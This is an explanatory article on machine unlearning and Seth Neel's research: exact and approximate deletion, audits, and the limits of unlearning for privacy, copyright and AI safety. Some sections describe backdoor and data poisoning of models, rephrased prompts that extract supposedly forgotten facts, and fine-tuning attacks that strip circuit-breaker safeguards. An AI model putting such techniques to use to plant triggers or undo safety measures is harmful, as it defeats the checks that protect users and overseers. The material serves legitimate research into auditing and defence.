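# Seth Neel on what machine unlearning can and cannot deliver for AI safety

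## What does Seth Neel mean by unlearning, and when can it be guaranteed?

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained model so that chosen data or knowledge no longer affects it, or no longer shows in its outputs. The problem first arose in privacy law. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act let people ask a company to delete their data. A company can easily delete a row from a database, but removing the data from a trained model is hard because training spreads the effect of every example over the model's parameters (the numbers that fix its behaviour). Attackers can sometimes recover personal data from the finished model. The same problem now arises with copyrighted text and with knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

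Seth Neel has worked on unlearning since 2020, the year Neel received a PhD from the University of Pennsylvania under Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Seth Neel*. The thesis, *Towards Ethical Machine Learning*, is about algorithms for privacy and fairness. Neel then became an assistant professor at Harvard Business School and ran the SAFR AI Lab there. According to the lab's website, Neel has joined Google Research as of 2025 and the lab takes no new students. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) lists both Google and Harvard as Neel's affiliations.

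ML Anthology's *Neel, Seth* lists fifteen publications. Six are clearly about unlearning, and all six have co-authors. The only paper Neel wrote alone is about private regression. The claims in the unlearning papers therefore belong to Neel and the co-authors together, and the best evidence of Neel's own opinions is what Neel has told the press.

### Retraining as the standard

Suppose a company has trained a model on a million records, and a thousand people ask to leave. Their records are the forget set, and the other 999,000 are the retain set. The retrained model is what the company would get if it threw the old model away and trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Researchers treat it as the standard of successful deletion for an obvious reason: the thousand records played no part in making it. (The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Revolutionizing Data Privacy*, a summary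 of some of Neel's later work, uses the name "oracle" for the same thing.)

Checking a model against this standard takes more than comparing parameters, because training involves chance, including in the starting weights and the order of the data. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) point out in *Machine Unlearning* that two models trained on the same data can have different parameters, and that models trained on different data can have the same parameters. They therefore define unlearning in terms of distributions. The distribution of models produced by training on all the data and then unlearning the forget set should be identical to the distribution produced by training without the forget set.

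Exact unlearning meets that definition. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues) describes approximate unlearning as an attempt to get close to the parameters exact unlearning would produce, with less computation. Approximate unlearning can come with a proof, but for neural networks it usually has to be checked by testing. The word "unlearning" is also used for suppression, which makes a model less likely to output certain content regardless of what remains in its parameters. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Kairouz, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024), which Neel co-authored, discusses this usage.

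One way to achieve exact unlearning in a neural network is to organize the training in advance so that deleting a record requires redoing little of it. Bourtoule and colleagues' scheme, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), divides the data into shards, with each example in only one, and trains a separate model on each shard. The models vote on every prediction. To remove a record, the company retrains only the model for that record's shard. Each model trains on its shard one slice at a time, and the company saves a copy before adding each slice, so retraining can start from the last copy saved before the record was added.

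How much time sharding saves depends on the task. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues handled eight deletions from a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition dataset, they handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times as fast, and top-five accuracy (how often the right label is among the model's five best guesses) dropped by 19.45 points because models trained on small shards are weak. Starting from a model pretrained on other data reduced the loss to about two points, but that solves the problem only if nobody asks for their data to be removed from the pretraining set. Sharding also stops saving time once there are about three times as many deletion requests as shards, because most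 shards then need retraining anyway.

SISA's advantage is its generality. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) classes it as exact and notes that the loss function (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce) need not be strongly convex, a condition that Neel's first proofs in this area depend on. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) also builds on the idea of isolating data, describing language models in which particular neurons correspond to particular sources of text. An operator removes a source by routing around its neurons or permanently setting them to zero. The models match a standard design on general language benchmarks.

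### Neel's own account

In January 2024, Neel spoke to the news site Axios for *Machine forgetting*, an article on how hard it is to make AI forget. He said the computing cost makes removing the data and training again basically a "non-starter". Retraining still defines what counts as successful unlearning, though hardly anyone can afford it.

Other researchers in the article complained that the field had not settled on a goal. Gautam Kamath, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, called it "a little messy right now", partly because nobody had a good way to measure whether something is gone. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, said there were no clear definitions of what is being unlearned or what unlearning it would mean. Neel, by contrast, said there is a working definition, which is to return the model to a state "close to a model that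 would have resulted without these points". Neel also thought reasonable metrics existed, and pointed to work by Peter Triantafillou, a data scientist at the University of Warwick, and to Neel's own research on whether an attacker can tell that certain examples were in the training data.

"For simple models, we know how to do unlearning and have rigorous guarantees," Neel told Axios. For more complex models, he said, there was no "consensus on a single best method and there may never be", and there was "a lot more work to be done".

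Neel also thought that the amount of deletion required depends on the use, and that some uses are not "super, high-stakes end-of-the-world". For copyright, it might be enough to stop a model from reproducing a text word for word, even if someone could still work out that the text had been in the training data. Neel expected the model's owner and whoever wants the deletion to negotiate some of these requirements case by case.

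The article then discusses information with potentially catastrophic security consequences or serious privacy concerns, which could need to be unlearned completely. Lipton said that no actionable methods existed for these cases, and that policymakers should for now assume that "mature unlearning technology does not exist". The article does not attribute this view to Neel, but it is compatible with his. He claimed rigorous guarantees only for simple models, and a model that could provide useful information about weapons would not be simple.

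### A guarantee for convex models

Neel's working definition leans heavily on the word "close". Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, had already given it an exact meaning, which they adapted from earlier work on data deletion and ultimately from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much an algorithm's output can reveal about any one of its inputs. Let U be the model that the company publishes after unlearning, and R the model that it would have published after full retraining. Both are random. They are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every set S of possible models,

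Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ S] + δ,

and the same holds with U and R swapped. Take ε = 0.1 and ignore δ, which is normally tiny. Any outcome that has a 20% chance under retraining then has at most about a 22% chance under unlearning. Whatever test an observer runs on the published model, the result will say very little about which procedure the company used. At ε = 0 and δ = 0 the two distributions coincide and the unlearning is exact.

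To run the algorithm, the company keeps a private copy of its model. When a deletion request comes in, the company removes the example from the dataset and runs gradient descent on the remaining data. Gradient descent, the ordinary training method, moves the parameters a little at a time in the direction that reduces the loss. Here it starts from the current model instead of an arbitrary point and runs for a fixed number of steps. Before publishing the model, the company adds random Gaussian noise to every parameter.

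The proof requires the loss to be strongly convex, Lipschitz and smooth. Strong convexity means that its curvature is at least m everywhere, so it has a single lowest point. The Lipschitz condition caps its slope at L, and smoothness caps its curvature at M. Under the first two conditions, with n examples, adding or deleting one moves the lowest point by at most 2L/(mn).

With 10,000 examples and both L and m equal to 1, the optimum moves by at most 2/10,000, or 0.0002, while the same constants limit the whole space of allowed parameters to a width of 2. Gradient descent starts from the old model, which is therefore already very near the new optimum. Each step multiplies the remaining distance by at most (M − m)/(M + m), which is one half if M is 3. Ten steps then divide the distance by at least 1,024, leaving at most about 0.0000002.

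The theorem must also account for the fact that the company's model is never exactly at the optimum, and that small errors could accumulate over thousands of requests. Neel and colleagues show that the errors stay bounded. As long as the dataset never falls below half its original size, the leftover distance in this example stays under about 0.0000004, however many requests arrive. The company then adds noise to mask that distance. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, their formula requires noise with a standard deviation of about 0.000004 on each parameter. With one step of descent per request instead of ten, the noise would have to be about a thousand times larger, which would make the published model correspondingly less accurate.

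The update saves fewer steps over retraining than one might expect in such a simple example. Training from scratch to the same precision takes about 24 steps by the paper's formula, compared with ten for the update. The difference grows only logarithmically with the size of the dataset.

The private copy carries no noise and does not satisfy the guarantee, so anyone who stole it could learn more than the published model reveals. For strongly convex losses, Neel and colleagues give a second version that saves only the noisy model but needs extra steps per request. An attacker who sees a model both before and after a deletion can sometimes work out whose data was deleted, as other researchers had demonstrated against SISA. Descent-to-Delete limits this risk by drawing fresh noise for each publication, which keeps the pair of models together differentially private, with ε and δ doubled.

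Linear and logistic regression can meet these conditions, if necessary with a penalty on large parameters that makes the bowl steeper but reduces accuracy somewhat. Neural networks do not meet them, because their loss surface has many low points. Nothing like the 2L/(mn) bound holds on such a surface, since removing one example may lead training to settle at a different low point, far from the first. Descent from the old model would then arrive somewhere that retraining might never have reached, and no one could calculate how much noise would hide the difference. Karchmer and colleagues make a similar point about the methods that trace predictions back to training data. Many of these methods assume convexity and training to convergence, and in deep learning often neither assumption holds.

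### When people choose deletions after seeing the model

SISA does not require convexity, so it can be used on neural networks, with some loss of accuracy. But *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021), which Neel and Roth co-authored, points out that the proofs for SISA and several other methods implicitly assume that people choose their deletions without regard to the published model. In practice, people may ask for deletion because of what a model reveals about them. For example, a security researcher might publish an attack that exposes one group of people, and the whole group might then ask to have their data deleted.

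In their counterexample, every example in the dataset appears twice. The data is split at random into three shards, and one model trains on each. Each model is a lookup table that returns the right label for an example it trained on and a blank for anything else. The three models then vote. About two times in three, the two copies of an example land in different shards, so two models return the right label and the majority is correct. Otherwise both copies land in the same shard, so only one model returns the label and the majority vote is blank.

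Now suppose someone requests the deletion of every example that the ensemble gets right. SISA removes them, and the ensemble is then wrong on every example left. Full retraining would have split the data afresh and got about two-thirds of the remaining examples right. An observer could easily tell the two results apart, and Gupta and colleagues prove that no value of ε, however large, makes the guarantee hold. The deleted records are gone from every shard, but SISA keeps the old random split, which now reveals information about those records because of the pattern of requests.

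The same thing happens with real networks. The team trained SISA ensembles of image classifiers on three standard datasets and made the individual models public. Networks tend to be overconfident on examples they trained on, so the team guessed that each example belonged to the shard of the model most confident about it. They then deleted the examples they had assigned to half of the shards and checked whether the models for those shards had become less accurate than the rest. With full retraining, this would happen half the time, but with SISA it happened more often.

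The repair by Gupta and colleagues uses differential privacy to protect the random split, rather than the training data it normally protects. They add noise to the vote so that published predictions reveal almost nothing about which example went to which shard. People who choose deletions based on those predictions then choose almost independently of the split, so the original guarantee holds with slightly worse parameters. The result covers any kind of model, including neural networks, and any training method.

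The method requires frequent retraining because every prediction uses up part of a fixed privacy allowance, and when the allowance is gone the company has to retrain everything on a new split. With a total allowance of ε = 0.5, a privacy parameter of 0.01 per prediction and δ at one in a million, the formula permits 22 predictions between retrainings. Gupta and colleagues concede that their constants will not give useful parameters "in most realistic settings". In their experiments, however, modest noise during training, far less than the proof requires, defeated their own attack with only a small loss of accuracy. This result covers only that attack, and a cleverer one might require more noise.

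The basic algorithm of Descent-to-Delete needs no such repair. It draws its noise after the deletion request arrives, so nobody can have used that noise to choose what to delete. A second algorithm in the same paper, which splits the data at random during training, shares SISA's weakness.

The guarantees in both papers depend on their parameters, so a company could truthfully advertise "provable deletion" with an ε so large that the guarantee is nearly meaningless. Gupta and colleagues anticipate this problem and recommend that anyone who deploys such a system publicly state what it guarantees, including the parameter settings.

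## Why does approximate unlearning need strong audits?

For most neural networks, a company can't guarantee that unlearning has worked. It fine-tunes its finished model (trains it a little further) in a way that should remove the forget set's influence, then has to test whether it did. Neel and various co-authors have published both a method of this kind and a set of tests that eight other methods failed.

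### The missing targets

Further training on the retain set, the approach of Descent-to-Delete, is not enough for a neural network. In *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024), Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, including Neel as senior author, explain that the original model already fits the forget set well, and more training on other data barely changes its predictions there. Many unlearning methods therefore add gradient ascent to raise the loss on the forget set, while training on the retain set to preserve the model's performance on other data.

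The loss on each forgotten example should rise to what it would be in a model retrained without the forget set, but nobody knows that number without retraining. Suppose the forget set contains two photographs of dogs. The retain set has dozens of pictures much like the first, so a retrained model would still recognize it and its loss should hardly move. The second shows an odd dog in an odd pose, which the model could only get right by memorizing it, so its loss should rise a lot. Gradient ascent raises both losses for as long as it runs. Georgiev and colleagues call this the "missing targets" problem and credit Jamie Hayes and others with identifying it earlier. Georgiev's team tracked single images through SCRUB, a popular unlearning method, and found that no single stopping time suits them all, because different images reached the right level at different times and many then overshot it.

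To measure such errors, they propose a metric called KLoM (KL divergence of margins). They train 100 models on the retain set alone. They train another 100 on all the data and run the unlearning method on each. For any given image, every model has a margin, a number that is higher the more strongly the model favours the right label. Sorting the margins into 20 bins gives one histogram for the retrained models and one for the unlearned models, and the score is

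KLoM = Σ P(b) · ln[P(b) / Q(b)], summed over the bins b,

where P(b) is the share of retrained models in bin b and Q(b) the share of unlearned ones. Zero means that the histograms coincide. An empty bin counts as 0.00001, which caps the score at about 12, and a score near the cap means that the histograms hardly overlap. The team computes KLoM for images in the forget set, the retain set and a held-out set, and reports the 95th percentile as well as the average, so a good average cannot hide a few bad failures.

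The strongest earlier test, U-LiRA, uses membership inference, which means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data. An unlearning method passes if membership inference cannot distinguish deleted images from images the model never saw. But a model ruined by unlearning also passes, because it performs equally badly on both sets. Georgiev and colleagues got a nearly perfect U-LiRA score with gradient ascent by letting the model's accuracy drop by 20%. KLoM detects this failure because a ruined model does not behave like a retrained one.

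### Datamodel Matching

Their own method, Datamodel Matching, estimates the missing targets and then trains towards them. The estimates come from data attribution, which measures how each training example affects a model's predictions. The team trained 20,000 networks, each on a random half of the data, and used regression to find a weight β_i(x) for the effect of training example i on the output for image x. To predict what the retrained model would output, they subtract the weights of the forget set from the current output f(x):

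h(x) = f(x) − Σ β_i(x), summed over the examples i in the forget set.

They then fine-tune the model until its outputs match these predictions on the forget set and on a small sample of the retain set. Every example now has its own target, so longer training rarely does harm.

They tested the method on two image-recognition datasets, CIFAR-10 (50,000 small training photographs in ten classes) and Living-17 (a subset of ImageNet). Some forget sets were random, and others were clusters of similar images, such as dogs facing the same way. Fine-tuning on the true outputs of a retrained model came close to matching full retraining with less than 5% of the compute. Training from scratch needed more than 60% of a full run to do as well on the forget set. Predicted outputs worked nearly as well as true ones. Datamodel Matching had better KLoM scores than every earlier method in the comparison, and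 those methods often did worse overall than leaving the model unchanged.

Some unlearning methods also damaged the model. At the settings that gave each method its best KLoM score on the forget set, SCRUB's accuracy fell to about 82% on two of the nine CIFAR-10 forget sets, and gradient ascent's fell to 11% on one, barely better than guessing. Retraining gave about 88.5%. Datamodel Matching came close to that, at between 89.5% and 89.9%, about a point higher.

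The 5% figure leaves out the computation needed for attribution. Training 20,000 networks on half the data takes about as much computation as 10,000 full training runs, so a company would have to handle more than 10,000 separate deletion requests before it saved any. The team found that 1,000 networks are enough for effective unlearning, which lowers that threshold to roughly 500 requests. TRAK, a faster attribution technique, needs about a thousandth of the computation and gives worse results, though still better than the older methods. But every experiment removed only one forget set, so nobody has yet shown that the savings last over the number of requests needed to offset the initial computation. Georgiev and colleagues warn that the weights may need recalibrating after many updates. Extending the method to language models would also take a lot of computation, because they choose among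 tens of thousands of possible tokens instead of ten labels.

### Deleting poisoned data

Neel also helped supervise a much less encouraging study, *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024). Data poisoning means altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves or carries a detectable trace. The researchers trained models on partly poisoned data, gave each unlearning method the full list of poisoned examples, and checked whether the effects of the poison went away. This should be an easy case, since a company cleaning up after a real attack would seldom have the full list.

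They used four kinds of poison:

- Indiscriminate poison lowers the model's accuracy on everything.
- Targeted poison makes an image classifier mislabel particular test images.
- Backdoor poison makes a language model give a chosen answer whenever a trigger word appears.
- Gaussian poison is random noise that has little effect on accuracy but leaves a trace that an auditor can look for.

Pawelczyk and colleagues used ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 language model, which they fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They allowed each of eight unlearning methods up to 10% of the computing used for the original training, a limit they consider generous.

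For indiscriminate poison, the measure of success is simply how much accuracy comes back. These are the results on CIFAR-10, in percent, after ten passes through the data:

| | 750 poisoned images | 1,000 | 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model, no unlearning | 81.67 | 77.20 | 69.62 |
| Further training on the retain set | 87.71 | 87.57 | 86.69 |
| SCRUB | 85.48 | 85.45 | 84.15 |
| Further training of the last layers only | 71.20 | 72.69 | 63.80 |
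| Last layers trained again from scratch | 49.90 | 50.65 | 43.26 |
| Gradient ascent | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Retrained model | 89.24 | 89.24 | 89.24 |

Three of the five methods in the table left the model less accurate than the poison had. Further training on the retain set did best and recovered most of the lost accuracy, so a company that checked only accuracy would have concluded that the poison was gone. But this method typically failed against targeted and Gaussian poison. None of the eight methods removed every kind of poison, and success on one model did not carry over to the other. For example, gradient ascent reduced the Gaussian and targeted poison in the image classifier but did not have a similar effect on GPT-2.

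### Why Gaussian noise works as an audit

To plant the Gaussian poison, the auditor adds random noise ξ to the chosen training examples and keeps a record of it. After the unlearning, the auditor takes the clean version of each example and computes the gradient g of the model's loss with respect to the input, which is the direction of change in the image that would raise the loss fastest. The score for that example is

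I = (g · ξ) / (σ‖g‖),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model does not depend on ξ, then g and ξ are unrelated, and the scores follow a standard normal distribution with an average of zero. Training on the noisy example leaves a slight imprint of ξ in the parameters, and this pushes the average above zero. Successful deletion should bring it back to zero.

The imprint can be too faint to detect in any one example but obvious across the whole set. Suppose it raises the average score by 0.3. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of fresh noise would then flag only about 2% of the planted noise, so the auditor could say very little about a particular image. But the average of 750 independent scores has a standard error of about 0.04, so a shift of 0.3 would be about eight standard errors.

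The usual membership inference test, by contrast, guesses that an example was in the training data if the model's loss on it falls below a threshold. But networks also have low loss on many images they have never seen, so to keep false alarms down to 1%, the auditor must set the threshold so low that the test catches few real members. Most of the eight methods did well on this test, and an auditor who relied on it might have passed them all. The Gaussian test showed that traces of the forget set remained. Stronger membership tests compare the loss on each example with the loss expected for that example, but estimating those expected losses requires training hundreds of models. The Gaussian test needs only one training run, because the auditor chose the noise and knows exactly what to look for.

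Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures. Poisoned examples move the model further than ordinary ones, so a method that uses little compute may not be able to move it all the way back. They also move it in directions that the clean data does not cover, so further training on clean data cannot reverse the change. The evidence for both comes from linear and logistic regression, where the team could calculate the right answer. Georgiev and colleagues similarly found that, in a linear model with ordinary data, less than 0.01% of the change needed to delete five examples lay in directions that the retain set spans.

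The study shows that passing the usual test is poor evidence that these methods remove ordinary records, though I would not conclude that they leave every such record in place. Poison is unusual data, and the first explanation suggests that a method which fails to remove it might still delete ordinary records. This limitation matters less for the Gaussian poison, which nobody optimized to do damage. A definition of deletion that compares the result with retraining also covers unusual data. Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that the methods are not yet "ready for prime time" and offer limited benefit over retraining. Datamodel Matching was not among the eight methods tested, so its performance on this test is unknown.

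### Language models that answer when asked differently

A common way to check whether a chatbot has forgotten deleted material is to ask about it. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), by Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, examines how much this check can miss. Microsoft Research describes the study in a November 30 post, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026).

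The researchers taught a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, the biographies of 200 invented authors, which it could not have learned about anywhere else. They then used four methods to make it forget two of the authors. They measured "forget quality", which is how closely the model's answers to plain questions about those two resemble the answers of a model that never saw them, with 1 as the best possible score. A second language model then rewrote the 40 questions in eight styles and kept revising those that failed. A third model scored how much of the right answer each response revealed, from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.2 counted as a leak.

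| Method | Forget quality | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |

The first three methods train the model away from its old answers, and RMU disrupts its internal activations on the forget set. SimNPO had an almost perfect forget quality, yet the model still gave one author's birthplace word for word. Multiple-choice versions of the questions produced leak rates of 45% to 70%, while some other styles reached 90% or more. Translating the plain questions into seven other languages produced leaks in only 2.95% of cases, though the team measured those leaks differently.

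The team also tested in-context unlearning, a method Neel developed with Martin Pawelczyk and Himabindu Lakkaraju. It leaves the model's parameters unchanged and puts examples with wrong answers into the prompt. It did badly even on plain questions, with a forget quality of 0.405 for two authors and 0.006 for twenty, so the team did not test it on the rewritten ones.

The absolute leak rates are probably overestimates. When a person checked ten of the judge's decisions, three were wrong, and in two of those the judge had counted a false answer as a leak. The study also gives no leak rate for a model that never saw the authors, which would show how often the judge counts a plausible guess as a leak. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) adds that many tests put new information into the model, which makes it hard to know what was there before. One of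 the ten checked questions does this by stating a fact about the author and asking how it influenced the author's work, so a model with no memory of the biography could have produced much of the answer that counted as a leak. These problems don't explain the answers that reproduced an invented biography word for word, and those answers are enough to show that a high forget quality does not mean the facts are gone.

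### Who could check a developer's claim?

Someone outside the company could not easily run most of these tests. KLoM requires 100 retrained models. The Gaussian noise has to be added to the data before training, and checking for it afterward requires gradients, which a company would not normally give to its customers. Anyone with access to a chatbot can try different questions, but if nothing leaks, they may not have asked the right one yet.

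Karchmer and colleagues study a narrower problem, which is how someone with little computing power can check attribution scores supplied by a developer with a lot of it. In their example, a company pays people for their data in proportion to the scores, so it can halve its bill by halving every score. An outsider could train some models on random subsets of the data and measure the error when the scores are used to predict those models' outputs. But if the error is 0.22, the outsider cannot tell whether that is the lowest achievable or whether honest scores would have had an error of 0.022.

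The outsider therefore needs to know the lowest error that any set of scores could achieve. An existing algorithm can estimate this without finding the scores, but it needs on the order of 1/ε³ trained models, where ε is the gap the outsider will tolerate. In the protocol, the developer does most of that training. The outsider sends a list of random subsets, with a random seed for each, and secretly marks about 1/ε² of them. The developer trains a model on every subset and returns all the models along with the scores. The outsider repeats the marked runs and rejects everything if any result differs. If all the results match, the outsider uses the returned models to estimate both the error of the developer's scores and the lowest possible error, and accepts the scores if the two are close enough.

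The repeated runs will almost certainly catch a developer who fakes many of the models, and Karchmer and colleagues prove that faking only a few cannot distort the estimate enough to matter. An honest developer passes with high probability, and bad scores get through only with a small probability δ, even if the developer has unlimited computing power. With ε at 0.1, and ignoring constant factors, the outsider trains about 100 models instead of 1,000. That number does not grow with the size of the dataset, but the computation needed for each run does, and an outside auditor is unlikely to repeat even one training run of a leading language model. The outsider also needs the training data, which in a deletion audit would include the records that people want deleted.

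Even a successful check would not prove that the developer deleted anything. It shows that the scores are nearly the best available for predicting the results of training on random subsets of the data, but the outsider never examines the model that customers use. The best available scores may still predict poorly, and a real forget set is usually small and far from random. Georgiev and colleagues saw the effect of this when they used more compute for attribution. Predictions for random subsets kept improving, while the quality of unlearning levelled off.

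An auditor could go further than either paper by using verified scores to predict the retrained model's outputs and comparing them with the outputs of the model in service. A mismatch would be good evidence that the deletion had failed, but a match would be weaker evidence of success, because the developer could keep the old model and subtract the forget set's predicted effect from each answer. Georgiev and colleagues describe this shortcut as practical, though slow, when only the outputs matter. They add that privacy may also require deleting the original model, which an auditor who sees only outputs cannot check.

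## Would deleting the data make a model safe?

The audits use the retrained model as their standard, which is not enough for someone worried about weapons, because the retrained model could itself be dangerous. Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) examine this problem for copyright, privacy and safety in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. Neel is 32nd of the paper's 37 authors, who include computer scientists, lawyers and policy researchers, so the argument is only weak evidence of what he thinks.

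### Two goals under one name

Removal means eliminating the effect of specific training examples on a model's parameters, while suppression only makes certain outputs less likely. Cooper and colleagues count several common techniques as suppression: further training that steers a model away from a topic, filters that block prompts or answers, and instructions the developer adds to every prompt. They say these arguably have nothing to do with unlearning and are closer to alignment, which means getting models to behave as their developers intend.

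Deleting data works for discrete items, such as a paper on designing viruses, which a company can find and remove from its dataset before training again. A company can't do this with latent information, which a model infers from patterns across many examples. Someone who has learned all of high-school chemistry can derive the formulas of toxic molecules, even though the course contains no recipe for poison. To be sure of removing that ability from a model, a company would have to delete the chemistry data.

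The paper lists five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what the methods do. The first is that suppressing information is not a substitute for removing it. The information may still be in the parameters, and an unusual prompt may bring it out, as happened with the invented authors' biographies. How much this matters depends on the rule the company has to follow. A filter will probably not satisfy a law that requires a company to remove someone's data from the training set. But in its 2019 ruling on the right to be forgotten, the European Union's Court of Justice required Google to keep certain links out of search results in member states, without necessarily requiring it to delete the underlying data. Suppression can even conflict with deletion, since an operator may have to keep a piece of information to recognize and block it.

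The second mismatch is that removal does not guarantee suppression. The group's example is CommonCanvas, a text-to-image model trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. The dataset has no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but the character appears in people's own photographs, some of them from places like Disney World. When prompted for "Mickey Mouse", the model generates an image that a court could find substantially similar to Disney's character.

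CommonCanvas is in effect a retrained model whose forget set was every unlicensed Disney image. It fully meets the standard for successful deletion, yet it still draws Mickey Mouse. The developer could add the photographs to the forget set, then other cartoon mice, but at some point the deletions would start to damage the model's ability to draw things nobody objected to. Cooper and colleagues make the same point about Spider-Man. If a developer deletes only the copyrighted images, pictures of people in Halloween costumes remain. Deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders, red, blue and the human form would ruin the model.

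The Mickey Mouse case is better evidence of a forget set that was too narrow than of latent information. The photographs did show the character, so a more thorough search might have found them. The paper's phone number example is closer to real inference, because a model that has learned what phone numbers look like could produce a particular one even after the company has deleted every document containing it. But this example is hypothetical, and the paper gives no estimate of how often this happens.

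The third mismatch is between a model and its outputs, which also depend on what the user types. Suppose a woman has her records deleted and the company retrains its model from scratch. A user who knows her age and address puts them in a prompt, and the model guesses her health from what it learned about similar people. Her privacy is no better protected, even though the deletion worked. The fourth mismatch is between outputs and what people do with them, which changing the model can't control. The fifth is that removing or suppressing one thing can damage others, often unpredictably.

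### Where dangerous knowledge begins

Cooper and colleagues single out a claim in the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which Yoshua Bengio and others wrote for the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. The report says that machine unlearning "can help to remove certain undesirable capabilities", such as helping people make bioweapons or carry out cyberattacks.

The group objects that a capability does not correspond to a single item in a dataset. A few items are dangerous enough on their own to delete, and the paper's example is the molecular structure of the smallpox virus. But most of the worrying knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful applications, and much of it comes from combining harmless or useful facts. Someone deleting "synthetic biology" would have to decide whether each document counts as that or as ordinary biology, and there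 is no obvious principle for deciding.

Even a well-drawn boundary would not account for what the user contributes. A person who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule may only need the model to explain a difficult step. Another may be missing a single chemical reaction that is harmless in itself and appears in any textbook. Users can also paste the deleted material into the prompt, and the model can reason about it as if nothing had been removed. Some systems are also built to reduce the expertise a task requires. A model that suggests molecules for new drugs is useful because it helps people with less training, but it has no way to distinguish those who mean harm.

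These are good reasons to doubt that unlearning can guarantee safety. They are weaker objections to the sentence from the Seoul report, which claims only that unlearning can "help" with "certain" capabilities. Cooper and colleagues accept that unlearning may make some unsafe outputs less likely. Finding out how much less likely would take empirical work, and their argument is almost entirely conceptual.

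They therefore give unlearning a limited role, as one tool among many, alongside measures such as acceptable-use policies and licences. They want researchers to evaluate each method for a specific purpose instead of making general claims. They suspect that policymakers usually care more about suppression than removal. Since suppression is always imperfect, they expect regulators to ask whether a developer took reasonable steps rather than demand perfect results. They also recommend judging the whole system, including its filters. This is a problem for open-weight models, because anyone can download the parameters without the developer's filters.

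Above all, they warn policymakers not to expect a model that can do "everything but X". They note that a toaster can't design a bioweapon, but it also can't do much besides make toast.

### Filtering the data before training

If a developer never trains on dangerous material, there is nothing to unlearn. The model is equivalent to one retrained without that material, but it only has to be trained once, so it is a good test of how much removing data can do for safety.

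O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, ran this test for biological threats. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 biology documents on the subject and flagged every training document containing at least two of the terms. The stricter version dropped all flagged documents, about 8.4% of the main dataset and 9.4% of a smaller one used in the last stage of training. In the milder version, a second program reviewed the flagged documents from the last stage and restored about half. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered data.

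The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about hazardous biology when they had to evaluate each answer without seeing the others. The team found no loss of unrelated abilities. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the same 24,453 documents, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models held up far better than models protected after training. Other researchers had usually undone such protections within a few hundred steps. One of these protections, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activations on harmful text. It quickly stopped working even when the team fine-tuned on harmless Wikipedia articles. The same fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

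So removal can produce a good deal of suppression, at least for some kinds of knowledge, though it doesn't guarantee any. Ten thousand steps is still not many. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone able to do that could run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think getting good training data would be harder, and note that the documents and test questions they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to create.

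The same study also confirms one of the mismatches. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well because they could still read and reason about the missing facts. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a prompt containing the relevant information. The team avoided the boundary problem by using an existing benchmark, WMDP, to define dangerous knowledge and deliberately filtering too much rather than too little.

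The result for a much larger model is less encouraging. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, having removed material related to cyberattacks from its training because it planned to publish the parameters. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, so the score rose by 48 points even with the material removed, compared with 57 points when it was included. Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but a model that solves four out of five tasks is still good at hacking.

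Timing could explain much of the difference. Moonshot AI describes the model in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", so the company started from a model that could already do a third of the tasks. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier's (2026) summary of the announcement, Moonshot removed security data from mid-training, when a developer adds selected material after the bulk of the training, and from reinforcement learning, when the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Anything K3 had learned about hacking before those stages was already in its parameters.

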